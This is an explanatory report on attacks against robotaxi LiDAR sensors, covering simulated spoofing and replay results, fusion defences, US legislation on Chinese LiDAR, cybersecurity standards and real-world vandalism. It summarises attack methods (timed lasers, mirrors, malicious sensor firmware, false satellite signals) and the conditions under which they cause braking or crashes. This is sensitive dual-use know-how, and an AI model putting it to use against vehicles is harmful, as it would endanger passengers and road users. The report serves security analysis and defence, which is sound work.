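Suppose a robotaxi approaches a stopped car at 5 m/s, and the distance falls from 40 m to 20 m in four seconds. If the LiDAR then replays those four seconds in reverse, the stopped car seems to move back to 40 m away while the robotaxi actually reaches it.

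The researchers tried two of the attacks on Baidu's Apollo 7.0 in the CARLA simulator, using a program that intercepted data between the LiDAR and the driving software. The false object made the car brake hard, and the reverse replay made it crash into a stopped car. Both worked even though Apollo also had a camera. The paper doesn't give a success rate for these runs.

For a larger sample, the team used 36 recorded scenes from KITTI and 135 from nuScenes. The table shows the share of scenes in which the attack raised the software's estimate of danger, with KITTI first.

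| Attack | LiDAR only | With camera | Camera and monitor | Separate tracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False object | 97%, 100% | 56%, 36% | 25%, 22% | 3%, 2% |
| Forward replay | 33%, 31% | 44%, 31% | 28%, 17% | 8%, 2% |
| Reverse replay | 36%, 32% | 44%, 23% | 17%, 14% | 14%, 2% |
| Object moved along its rays | 65%, 67% | 60%, 57% | 35%, 41% | 0%, 1% |
| Object removed | 5%, 5% | 5%, 14% | 5%, 4% | 0%, 3% |

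Removing an object looks harmless in the last row because this measure counts only false alarms, and a car that no longer detects a pedestrian doesn't raise one.

### Two defences, and what they cost

The last two columns are the defences. The monitor keeps a separate score for each sensor. Many trackers add the evidence from all sensors into one score, and when a sensor misses an object it should detect with probability P, the score changes by

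log(1 − P)

If P is 0.9, each miss by the camera subtracts 2.3 from the total. Suppose each match in the LiDAR data adds 3. The total then rises by 0.7 per scan and reaches 7 after ten scans, which corresponds to a 99.9% probability that the object is real, although the camera has never detected it. Separate scores would be 30 for the LiDAR and −23 for the camera, and the monitor rejects the object because they are so far apart.

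The monitor is weaker when an attack shifts a real car's points nearer or farther along the LiDAR's rays, because the camera image still shows an object in that direction. The second defence therefore also estimates distances from the camera image, tracks objects separately in each sensor's data, and then combines the tracks. The paper's introduction gives a rate of dangerous outcomes under 5% for all attacks with this design, but the full results include rates of 8% and 14% for the replays on KITTI.

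Both defences treat a disagreement as a sign of a false object and delete the object, which helps an attacker who wants to hide something. On KITTI, removing an object made the ordinary camera and LiDAR system miss 0.06 more objects per scan than usual. The increase was 0.42 with the monitor and 0.43 with separate tracks, close to the 0.49 with no camera at all.

The team did all of this in simulation or on recordings, and it wrote its own malicious program instead of finding one in a product. The results apply to LiDARs from any country. The researchers reported the weaknesses to a large LiDAR manufacturer they don't name.

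### The Idaho review

In August 2026 TechCrunch reported that the US Department of Energy's Idaho National Laboratory was testing Chinese LiDARs for security weaknesses. Two unnamed sources said that one or more companies working on electric and self-driving vehicles were paying for the review, according to Gil's (2026) summary of the report, *U.S. Government Lab Reportedly Probing Chinese Lidar Security Risks*. The laboratory said it could not discuss the project.

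Cadena 3's *Un laboratorio del gobierno de EE.UU. investiga el lidar chino* reports that Rivian, General Motors, Ford, Lucid, Nuro and Uber said they didn't know about the US government laboratory's investigation of Chinese LiDAR. Hesai and RoboSense, the two leading Chinese suppliers, didn't reply. Neither account contains any findings. Companies that hope to buy cheap LiDARs would benefit if the laboratory found no problems, so it will matter whether it publishes its methods.

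### What US law restricts

American carmakers can still buy Chinese LiDARs. The Pentagon has put Hesai, RoboSense and Huawei on its 1260H list of Chinese military companies. In June 2026, the Pentagon was the only department with a ban on buying Chinese LiDAR, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Cosponsors the SAFE LiDAR Act* (2026). A 2025 Commerce Department rule restricts Chinese and Russian connectivity parts and software in cars but does not cover LiDARs.

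Three bills would go further:

| Bill | Main sponsors | Effect on Chinese LiDAR | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securing Infrastructure from Adversaries Act | Budd and Baldwin (Senate); Johnson, with Moolenaar (House) | No Transportation Department contracts or grants for organisations that use it | Still a bill in August 2026 |
| SAFE LiDAR Act | Krishnamoorthi, with Moolenaar (House) | Phases out most new use | Sent to House committees in December 2025; Moolenaar joined in June 2026 |
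| Connected Vehicle Security Act | Moreno and Slotkin (Senate); Moolenaar and Dingell (House) | No outright ban; Commerce must examine the risks | On the House agenda for the week of 7 December 2026 |

The first bill would stop the department from funding or hiring any organisation that uses or buys LiDAR from certain foreign companies, according to Ripon Advance's *Johnson, Moolenaar unveil bipartisan bill to prohibit DOT from using LiDAR*. It would not restrict carmakers that have no contracts with the department or grants from it.

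The second would affect carmakers most. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Stopping Adversaries From Exploiting LiDAR Act of 2025* (2025) would give companies three years to stop buying new LiDARs from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Federal bodies and operators of critical infrastructure could not adopt such LiDARs once the act became law, and would have five years to replace those already in use. Products in use before the general ban could remain in use and receive replacement sensors.

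The Commerce Secretary would have to delay the general ban by two years if other suppliers couldn't meet demand. But new joint ventures and licences for making Chinese-designed LiDARs for American use would become illegal immediately. That could block a plan Rivian has considered to build LiDARs in the United States with Chinese technology.

The third bill is the closest to becoming law. Its sponsors announced a deal between the two chambers in early December, and the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026) describes the bill as a ban on connected vehicles, software and hardware linked to China. The bill mostly doesn't cover LiDAR. The U.S. Senate's *Connected Vehicle Security Act of 2026* (2026), the version introduced in April, defines the banned hardware in terms of radio communication and lists modems,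 antennas and similar parts. It also covers software that directly enables automated driving, so it could ban a Chinese object detector while allowing the Chinese sensor that supplies its data.

The House has since revised the bill. Land Line's *Cybersecurity concerns fuel OOIDA's support for Connected Vehicle bill* reports that the revised version would require the Commerce Department to study LiDAR's security risks. Vehicle and software restrictions would start in 2027 and hardware restrictions in 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Teamsters Endorse Connected-Vehicle Security Bill With House Review Possible* (2026). Both chambers and the president still have to approve the bill.

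### Four different worries

Politicians often run several dangers together when they talk about Chinese LiDAR. The evidence for them is very uneven.

#### Spying

A LiDAR on a car measures every street, port and bridge it passes. The House Select Committee on China says that data collected in the United States goes to China, but its example is Chinese-connected vehicles that sent about 90% of their data packets there. A car has its own internet connection and many sensors besides LiDAR, so this is weak evidence about where data from a LiDAR in an American car goes.

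Hesai's chief executive, David Li, told CNBC that the company's LiDARs don't have enough memory to store the data and that the data stays with the customer, according to the Taiwanese news site 鉅亨網. Limited memory wouldn't stop a sensor from sending data as it measures. Omer Keilaf, chief executive of the Israeli LiDAR maker Innoviz, says the data could be compressed and sent through a mobile chip. He says his seven years in Israeli intelligence taught him that this isn't very hard.

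A carmaker has some chance of noticing a LiDAR sending out its data, because there is so much of it. Waymo's older cars recorded about 1.8 million points a second. If each point's distance takes two bytes, that is about 13 gigabytes an hour, though a compressed map of fixed objects would be much smaller. Unless the LiDAR contains a hidden transmitter, the data also has to pass through the car's own network, where the carmaker can block it.

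#### Disabling many cars at once

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, warns that LiDAR processors could hide malicious code and that lasers on satellites could disable the sensors, according to CarSifu's *Chinese lidar sensors pose hacking risk to US defence equipment, says report*. A satellite laser would reach only a few cars at a time, because from 500 km up, a beam that widens by a tenth of a milliradian lights a patch 50 m across. If the laser could blind a LiDAR directly, it could blind American-made sensors as well as Chinese ones.

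Hidden code is more plausible, and an accident has shown what it might do. On 29 February 2024, self-driving vehicles with Hesai LiDARs stopped working for a day because Hesai's software mishandled the leap year. Li says this was a programming error, not an attack, and that Hesai fixed it quickly. There is no evidence to contradict him. But the fault stopped several customers' vehicles without anyone sending a command, so disconnecting a LiDAR from the internet wouldn't prevent a deliberate shutdown on a chosen date.

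#### Altered measurements

Hallyburton's group studied this danger. It is technically well supported, but neither the study nor the news reports describe a commercial LiDAR that altered its measurements on purpose. Li replies that cars also have cameras and radars, which can check the LiDAR. Most robotaxis do have them, but Apollo crashed in the simulator despite its camera, so whether the other sensors help depends on how the software combines them with the LiDAR.

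#### Dependence on one country

This concern has the strongest case, and it doesn't require any sabotage. Chinese companies have about 80% of the world market, according to the House committee. Rivian's chief executive, RJ Scaringe, says that for LiDARs costing a few hundred dollars, "all the real choices are coming out of China." Luminar, an American supplier, has gone bankrupt. If Chinese deliveries stopped, a carmaker that had designed its software around one Chinese sensor would have to find a replacement, then test its object detectors and perhaps retrain them.

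### Who gains from the argument

Keilaf's company competes with Hesai and RoboSense and would gain customers from a ban. His claim about compressing data can be tested whatever his motives, but his view of the likelihood of an attack deserves less weight. Hesai has an equally clear interest in denying the risk.

The same caution applies to claims about the Chinese military. Blue Orca, an investment firm that profits when share prices fall, published pictures of tanks that appear to carry Hesai LiDARs. According to Value The Markets' *Chinese LiDAR maker rejects report backing U.S. claims it supplies China's military*, Li replied that the Pentagon has accused Hesai only of supporting China's policy of "military-civil fusion", not of selling to any military body. Even if an army bought Hesai's sensors, that wouldn't show that the ones in American cars contain hidden code. *Mapping a Trade Tool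 Kit for National and Economic Security*, from the think tank CSIS, warns that such links are often unclear and that unsupported guesses can raise tensions without making anyone safer.

### What the cybersecurity rules require

UN Regulation No. 155 makes cybersecurity a condition for approving a new type of car. The European Union has applied it to all new cars since July 2024, but the United States hasn't adopted it. To comply, a carmaker must run an approved system for managing cyber risks, assess each type of vehicle for those risks, reduce any it finds, test the protections and watch for attacks after the cars are sold.

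The regulation's list of threats includes replacing a sensor with an unauthorised one, manipulating the information a sensor collects, and using parts designed to enable an attack. Carmakers also have to manage risks from their suppliers, so they can't leave a LiDAR's security entirely to its manufacturer. But the regulation doesn't prescribe a test for hidden code or require a second sensor to check the first.

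ISO/SAE 21434 is an international standard that many carmakers use to meet these duties. Under it, they check a supplier's security work and agree in writing who is responsible for what. The standard also sets out how to rate a threat by the harm it could do and how feasible it is. One of its methods rates feasibility by the time, skill, inside knowledge, access and equipment an attacker needs. A sensor's manufacturer has all five, so the attack would rate as highly feasible. The method doesn't cover whether the manufacturer would want to carry it out, which is a political judgement.

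#### Why signatures don't stop the manufacturer

With signed firmware, the manufacturer attaches a digital signature to each update using a secret key, and the LiDAR refuses any update whose signature doesn't match. This stops a hacker who doesn't have the key from installing a malicious update, but the manufacturer can still sign one.

To authenticate its data, the LiDAR similarly uses a secret key to compute a short code from each packet's contents and a running number, and the car checks the code. If someone changes a distance or replays an old packet on the way to the car, the check fails. This would have stopped the Apollo attack as the researchers ran it, between the sensor and the driving software. If the malicious program ran inside the LiDAR, it could change the distances before the LiDAR computed the code, and the false data would pass the check.

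A carmaker has more control if LiDAR updates also need its signature and it inspects the source code before signing. It can also keep the LiDAR off the internet. A Trojan built into the chip could survive all three measures and activate on a set date or when a certain pattern appears in the scene. To detect one, the car needs measurements from a sensor made by a different company, and software that doesn't just delete the measurements that don't match.

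## What it takes for false points to cause a crash

Most attacks on point clouds have caused nothing more than a wrong detection on a computer, and only a few have changed what a machine did. The table lists the most realistic test of each kind.

| Attack | Attacker's position | Equipment or access | Change in the point cloud | Most realistic test | Did a machine act wrongly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
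| Edited data file | Anywhere with access to the data | Usually the network's weights | Points move, appear or vanish | Software run on stored files | No machine involved |
| Laser, false object | Roadside | Laser timed to a LiDAR with a fixed firing pattern | A car or wall appears | Self-driving PIXKIT at up to 15 km/h | Yes, it stopped |
| Laser, hidden object | Roadside | Rapid-pulse laser that follows the car | Real points scatter | PIXKIT at 5 km/h; human driver at 60 km/h | Yes, the PIXKIT hit an inflatable car |
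| False points in line with a real car | Probably the same lane | Timed laser | The car seems nearer or farther | Altered recordings run through Apollo | Emergency stop, in a simulator |
| Radio waves | Within 5.5 m | Transmitter and antenna | Points appear, shift or vanish | LiDAR on a car at under 10 km/h | Detector errors only |
| Mirrors | Can leave after placing them | About $60 of mirrors | A copy of a real object appears | Self-driving Kia Soul in slow turns | Yes, it stopped |
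| Specially shaped object | Can leave after placing it | 3D printer and a detector to design against | Points form a misleading shape | Apollo on scans from a moving car | Detector errors only |
| False position | Roadside | Timed laser or swinging mirror | Landmarks seem to move | Electric wheelchair passing a mirror | Wrong turns, in simulation |
| Two lights at a stereo camera | Up to 13 m away at night | Two bright lights | A false obstacle appears | Drone flying at 1 m/s | Yes, it stopped and ignored the throttle |
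| Malicious software | Inside the LiDAR or its data link | Control of the LiDAR's data | Points move along their rays or vanish | Apollo in a simulator | Crash, in simulation |

All the real machines that reacted wrongly were moving slowly, and the only thing any of them hit was an inflatable car.

### Four conditions for harm

In their survey of 121 papers, Zhang, Luo and colleagues examined what must happen between a sensor error and a crash. For each type of attack, they drew a graph that traces the error from the attacker's action, through the vehicle's software, to a physical result such as hard braking. Each step has conditions, and the attack fails if the error doesn't meet them.

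One condition is precision, or how closely the error matches what the attacker intended. Weather, poor aim and not knowing the victim's exact equipment all reduce it. An attacker needs little precision to hide a pedestrian but a lot to produce a false lane change.

The error also has to persist over many scans. Zhang and colleagues give their top rating, high, only to attacks that succeed in at least 90% of scans. The 60 km/h attack on the Livox Horizon rates high when the car is 20 to 30 m from the pedestrian, where the detector missed the pedestrian 96% of the time, and medium at 10 to 20 m, where it missed 85% of the time. Even at the closer range, though, the simple tracker published with Waymo's dataset would be unable to keep following the pedestrian, because detections in 15% of scans are too few.

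To cause a crash, false points must appear close to the car's path, because a car doesn't need to brake hard for something far from it. The resulting error must also pass through sensor fusion, tracking and planning, any of which may discard it.

These ratings are expert judgements. Two specialists drew each graph separately and then settled their differences. Fifteen security researchers checked graphs for papers they had written or knew well, and at least 90% found them correct or largely correct on each of six measures. Only 53% were satisfied with how the graphs represent uncertainty. The graphs are useful for finding the weakest step in an attack, but they don't give the probability of a crash.

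### Two ways for a ghost car to cause braking

Zhang and colleagues use a false car as their main example. Placing it directly in front of the robotaxi would make the planner brake at once, but they consider this impractical within 5 m of a modern LiDAR. At 5 m, a car covers about 16 times as many of the LiDAR's rays as it does at 20 m, so the attacker has to place far more points correctly and over a much wider angle.

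However, a false car doesn't need to be that close when the robotaxi is moving fast. A robotaxi travelling at 15 m/s with a half-second reaction time covers 7.5 m before it brakes. If a stationary false car appears 20 m ahead, 12.5 m remain, and the required braking is

15² / (2 × 12.5) = 9 m/s²

which is about as hard as an ordinary car can brake on a dry road. Sato and colleagues injected a false wall at 20 to 30 m in front of a car moving at 60 km/h, so direct braking may be practical against older LiDARs with a fixed firing pattern.

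The other plan uses the robotaxi's predictions. Suppose the robotaxi is travelling at 10 m/s and a false car appears 30 m ahead and 6 m to the side, moving towards the robotaxi's lane at 2 m/s. Both would reach the same spot in three seconds, so the planner may brake immediately, although the false car is still outside the lane.

For this to work, the false car has to move 20 cm sideways with each scan. At 30 m, that is two columns of points on a VLP-16, whose measurements are about 0.2° apart. The false points in the nine-LiDAR study jumped by about 35 cm from scan to scan, but only along the line of sight, so the jumps would disturb the false car's apparent sideways motion much less.

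Zhang and colleagues believe existing lasers can produce a moving false car of this kind, but no road test has confirmed it. The closest result is a simulation by Hallyburton and colleagues, in which a tracker accepted eight of ten approaching clusters and predicted a collision. Earlier research on prediction found that sustaining an error over six scans is much harder than causing it in one.

### What the rest of the software does to an error

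Of the survey's 59 attacks on detection or positioning, researchers tested only 4 against sensor fusion. The effect on the other 55 is hard to predict because fusion programs differ so much. A camera made no difference when Yoshida and colleagues hid a parked car from Autoware's LiDAR, while three of the fusion detectors in another study rejected over 95% of simple false cars. In a separate 2026 review of 48 studies, Khan, Islam and Hasan also found too little testing against sensor fusion, on real roads and over long periods.

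Simple features of commercial-style software can also stop an attack, such as the one by Lou and colleagues that makes a parked car seem about to pull out. Baidu's Apollo smooths an object's path before predicting where it will go, and may skip the prediction if the object is moving too slowly. If the parked car's detected position jumps back and forth but after one second is only 10 cm from where it started, its average speed is 0.1 m/s, and Apollo could reasonably treat it as parked.

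Smoothing alone might let a steady drift through. According to Zhang and colleagues, the attack fails because Apollo doesn't predict the movement of static objects. They infer this from Apollo's design; their experiments covered other attacks. Earlier attacks exploited a neural network that Apollo uses only when an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings. Otherwise, Apollo relies mainly on the lanes, so an attack on the network may have no effect on most roads.

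Software can also make an error worse. Using a recorded drive, Zhang and colleagues made a detector label a nearby car as a motorcycle for half a second. The tracker started a new track for the motorcycle and dropped the car's track. The new track was too short for the prediction program to use, so the robotaxi no longer had a prediction for the car beside it.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues delayed the LiDAR data by one second, and a detector that combines LiDAR and camera data missed a vehicle 10 m ahead. A robotaxi moving at 15 m/s travels 15 m during that delay, so the LiDAR data puts a stationary object 15 m from its correct position relative to the robotaxi and no longer matches the camera data. They introduced the errors in both experiments directly into the software, so the experiments don't show that a laser could cause them. Other researchers have designed inputs that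 slow detection by more than eight seconds in some cases.

### Distorting a scan with false satellite signals

An attacker might be able to distort a point cloud without sending light to the LiDAR. *Fooling LiDAR Perception via Adversarial Trajectory Perturbation* (2021) proposed sending false satellite signals to a car that uses satellite positioning to correct its scans for its own motion. The car then corrects the scans wrongly, and the detector may miss an object.

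Zhang and colleagues doubt that this would work in practice. The method calculates the false positions from the victim's own LiDAR scan, which a distant attacker is unlikely to have. Satellite spoofing is also often precise only to within metres. To shift points by a chosen 10 cm during a 0.1-second scan, the attacker would have to change the car's estimated speed by exactly 1 m/s. Cars usually combine satellite data with inertial sensors, which would limit the error, and some LiDARs have a built-in motion sensor to correct scans for the car's movement.

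### Attacks outside research

A limited search of news reports and the web up to early December 2026 found no confirmed case of anyone using false signals against a vehicle's or robot's 3D sensors outside research. Such an attack could go unnoticed because LiDAR light is usually infrared, which people can't see, and a robotaxi that brakes for a false car looks like one with a software fault.

People attack robotaxis in simpler ways. The Los Angeles Times' *Shirtless man arrested after police say he climbed, vandalized a Waymo* (2026) describes a man who climbed onto a robotaxi in July and pulled pieces off its roof LiDAR. Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* reports that a man has blocked Waymos with his car and traffic cones and thrown eggs at them about 30 times since September.

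The closest thing to a sensor attack is "coning". In 2023 the San Francisco group Safe Street Rebel disabled driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, to protest against companies testing on the city's streets. KQED reported dozens of incidents, and the cars stayed put until someone removed the cone. Hackaday's *coning cars for fun and non profit* (2023) says the cone obstructs the sensors. Cuthbertson, in *Man accused of 'trapping' Waymos and pelting them with eggs*, says the software treats the cone as a construction hazard that the car must not pass. If Cuthbertson is right, the sensors measure the cone correctly and the protesters are exploiting the car's caution.

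#### Interference without an attacker

LiDARs can accidentally interfere with each other. *SSCATeR* (2025) tested two LiDAR drone-detection programs with interference from another LiDAR. Stray points accounted for 20 of one program's 106 false detections and 33 of the other's 332. Some stray points were about as bright as points from a real drone, which made the two harder to tell apart. These programs are probably more sensitive to interference than a car detector because a drone returns few points.

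Bright surfaces can have a similar effect. Gump, Henley and colleagues (2026), in *Ghosts in the Point Clouds*, studied LiDARs with a grid of pixels. Light from a reflective sign can scatter inside these sensors and reach pixels aimed elsewhere, which creates false objects and hides real ones. An investigator who finds false points in a car's data therefore has to rule out other LiDARs and glare before blaming an attacker.

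#### Jammers for police speed guns

Drivers already buy jammers that interfere with a laser distance sensor, the police speed gun. The gun sends pulses at a car and works out its speed from the changing distance. A jammer detects the pulses and sends out its own light, so the gun gets no reading. *Tired of Being Jammed?*, an article for police officers, says some jammers are sold as parking sensors.

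Laser jammers target police measuring devices rather than a vehicle's 3D sensing, but their use shows that people will use such equipment when they gain something from it, in this case by avoiding a fine. According to FindLaw, laser jammers are legal under US federal law but banned in many states. California's ban, in Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 28150*, covers devices designed to interfere with police speed measurement. It doesn't seem to cover a laser built to attack robotaxis, though other laws might.

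### Why not throw a rock?

Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, argued in 4brad's *Tricking LIDARS and robocars* (2015) that the attack by Petit and colleagues was little cause for worry. He wrote that anyone can make a robotaxi brake by throwing a ball into the road, while a laser attack is more complicated, works only on nearby cars, risks getting the attacker caught and gains them very little. Hackaday's *spoofing lidar could blind autonomous vehicles to obstacles* (2022) adds that carmakers never designed defences against people who drop rocks from bridges, because society relies on the law to deter them.

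Attackers' behaviour so far supports this argument. People have thrown rocks at Waymos, tried to run them off the road and set them on fire, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times*. People can protest, vent anger about lost jobs or frighten a passenger without using a laser.

A laser attack is easier to conceal than one with a rock. IEEE Spectrum's *researcher hacks selfdriving car sensors* notes that passengers might not notice an attack, and according to Communications of the ACM, the equipment can be small and portable, although it needs careful aiming. A rock leaves a dent and usually a witness, while a hidden laser leaves only unusual points in the car's data, and only if the car saves that data. So a laser would appeal most to someone who wants a crash to look like the robotaxi's fault, either to harm a particular person or to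 discredit the company. That attacker would still need the right robotaxi to arrive while the victim was in its path.

Laser attacks can also be repeated. A device that works on one robotaxi should work on others with the same LiDAR, and a mirror can stay at a junction after the attacker has left. But a person with a few cones can also stop one robotaxi after another, as the Denver case shows, and doesn't need to know which LiDAR the cars use.

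The strongest reply to the rock argument is that an attacker could target many vehicles at once, but this hardly applies to lasers. The device in the 60 km/h test could follow only one LiDAR at a time. Malicious software could reach a whole fleet, and Templeton himself considered remote hacking a far greater concern. Innoviz's Omer Keilaf fears that China could disable many LiDARs at once, though Cadena 3 notes that it is unclear how China would do this to robotaxis on the road.

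Relying on the law also has limits. Denver prosecutors initially declined to charge the egg thrower because he had caused no damage, although Waymo puts the cost of cleaning at $800 to $2,000 per car. The prosecutors are still collecting evidence. A laser that only makes a robotaxi stop leaves no physical damage, so prosecutors might have the same difficulty bringing charges.

### When stopping is what the attacker wants

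Slowing down or stopping during an attack limits collisions but lets the attacker hold up traffic. How far a car should slow down depends on what its other sensors can still detect. If they reliably detect obstacles within a distance L, the highest speed from which the car can stop in time is

v = √(a²t² + 2aL) − a·t

where a is its braking and t its reaction time. With braking of 6 m/s² and a reaction time of half a second, the results are:

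| Reliable detection distance | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|
| 20 m | 46 km/h |
| 10 m | 30 km/h |
| 5 m | 19 km/h |

A robotaxi with working cameras and radar might therefore keep driving at close to normal speed on a city street. On a motorway, slowing from 100 to 46 km/h creates another danger, because following traffic approaches at a relative speed of 54 km/h. A robot whose only obstacle sensor is the LiDAR under attack has to stop.

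A car that keeps driving slowly also moves out of the attacker's range. At 30 km/h, it covers 70 m in about eight seconds. A stationary car stays in the beam, as the PIXKIT did.

Passengers can suffer when a robotaxi stays stopped. In January 2026 a man in San Francisco punched the windows of a Waymo and shouted at the three people inside for about six minutes. The car did not move until he stepped far enough away, and Waymo's support staff told the passengers to stay inside, according to SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026). Driving off sooner might have injured him. Another passenger, whose Waymo was surrounded by five people on e-bikes in Los Angeles, said he felt safer than with a human driver, partly because the car's cameras were recording.

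Templeton thought it tolerable for pranksters to make cars stop occasionally, since people can already disrupt ordinary traffic. That is reasonable for single cars on quiet streets, but less so when a stopped robotaxi blocks an ambulance. San Francisco officials have already complained that driverless cars obstruct emergency vehicles.

Obstructing a car with false objects could be harder to trace than using a cone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could place false objects beside the road, outside the car's lane, and still make an overcautious planner stop. They also describe a longer attack that alternates between false objects and false predictions to keep a car stuck at a junction. They tested neither idea on a vehicle. Remote staff could look at the camera images and tell the car to continue, but they would need a reliable way to distinguish a false object from a real one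 that the cameras had missed.
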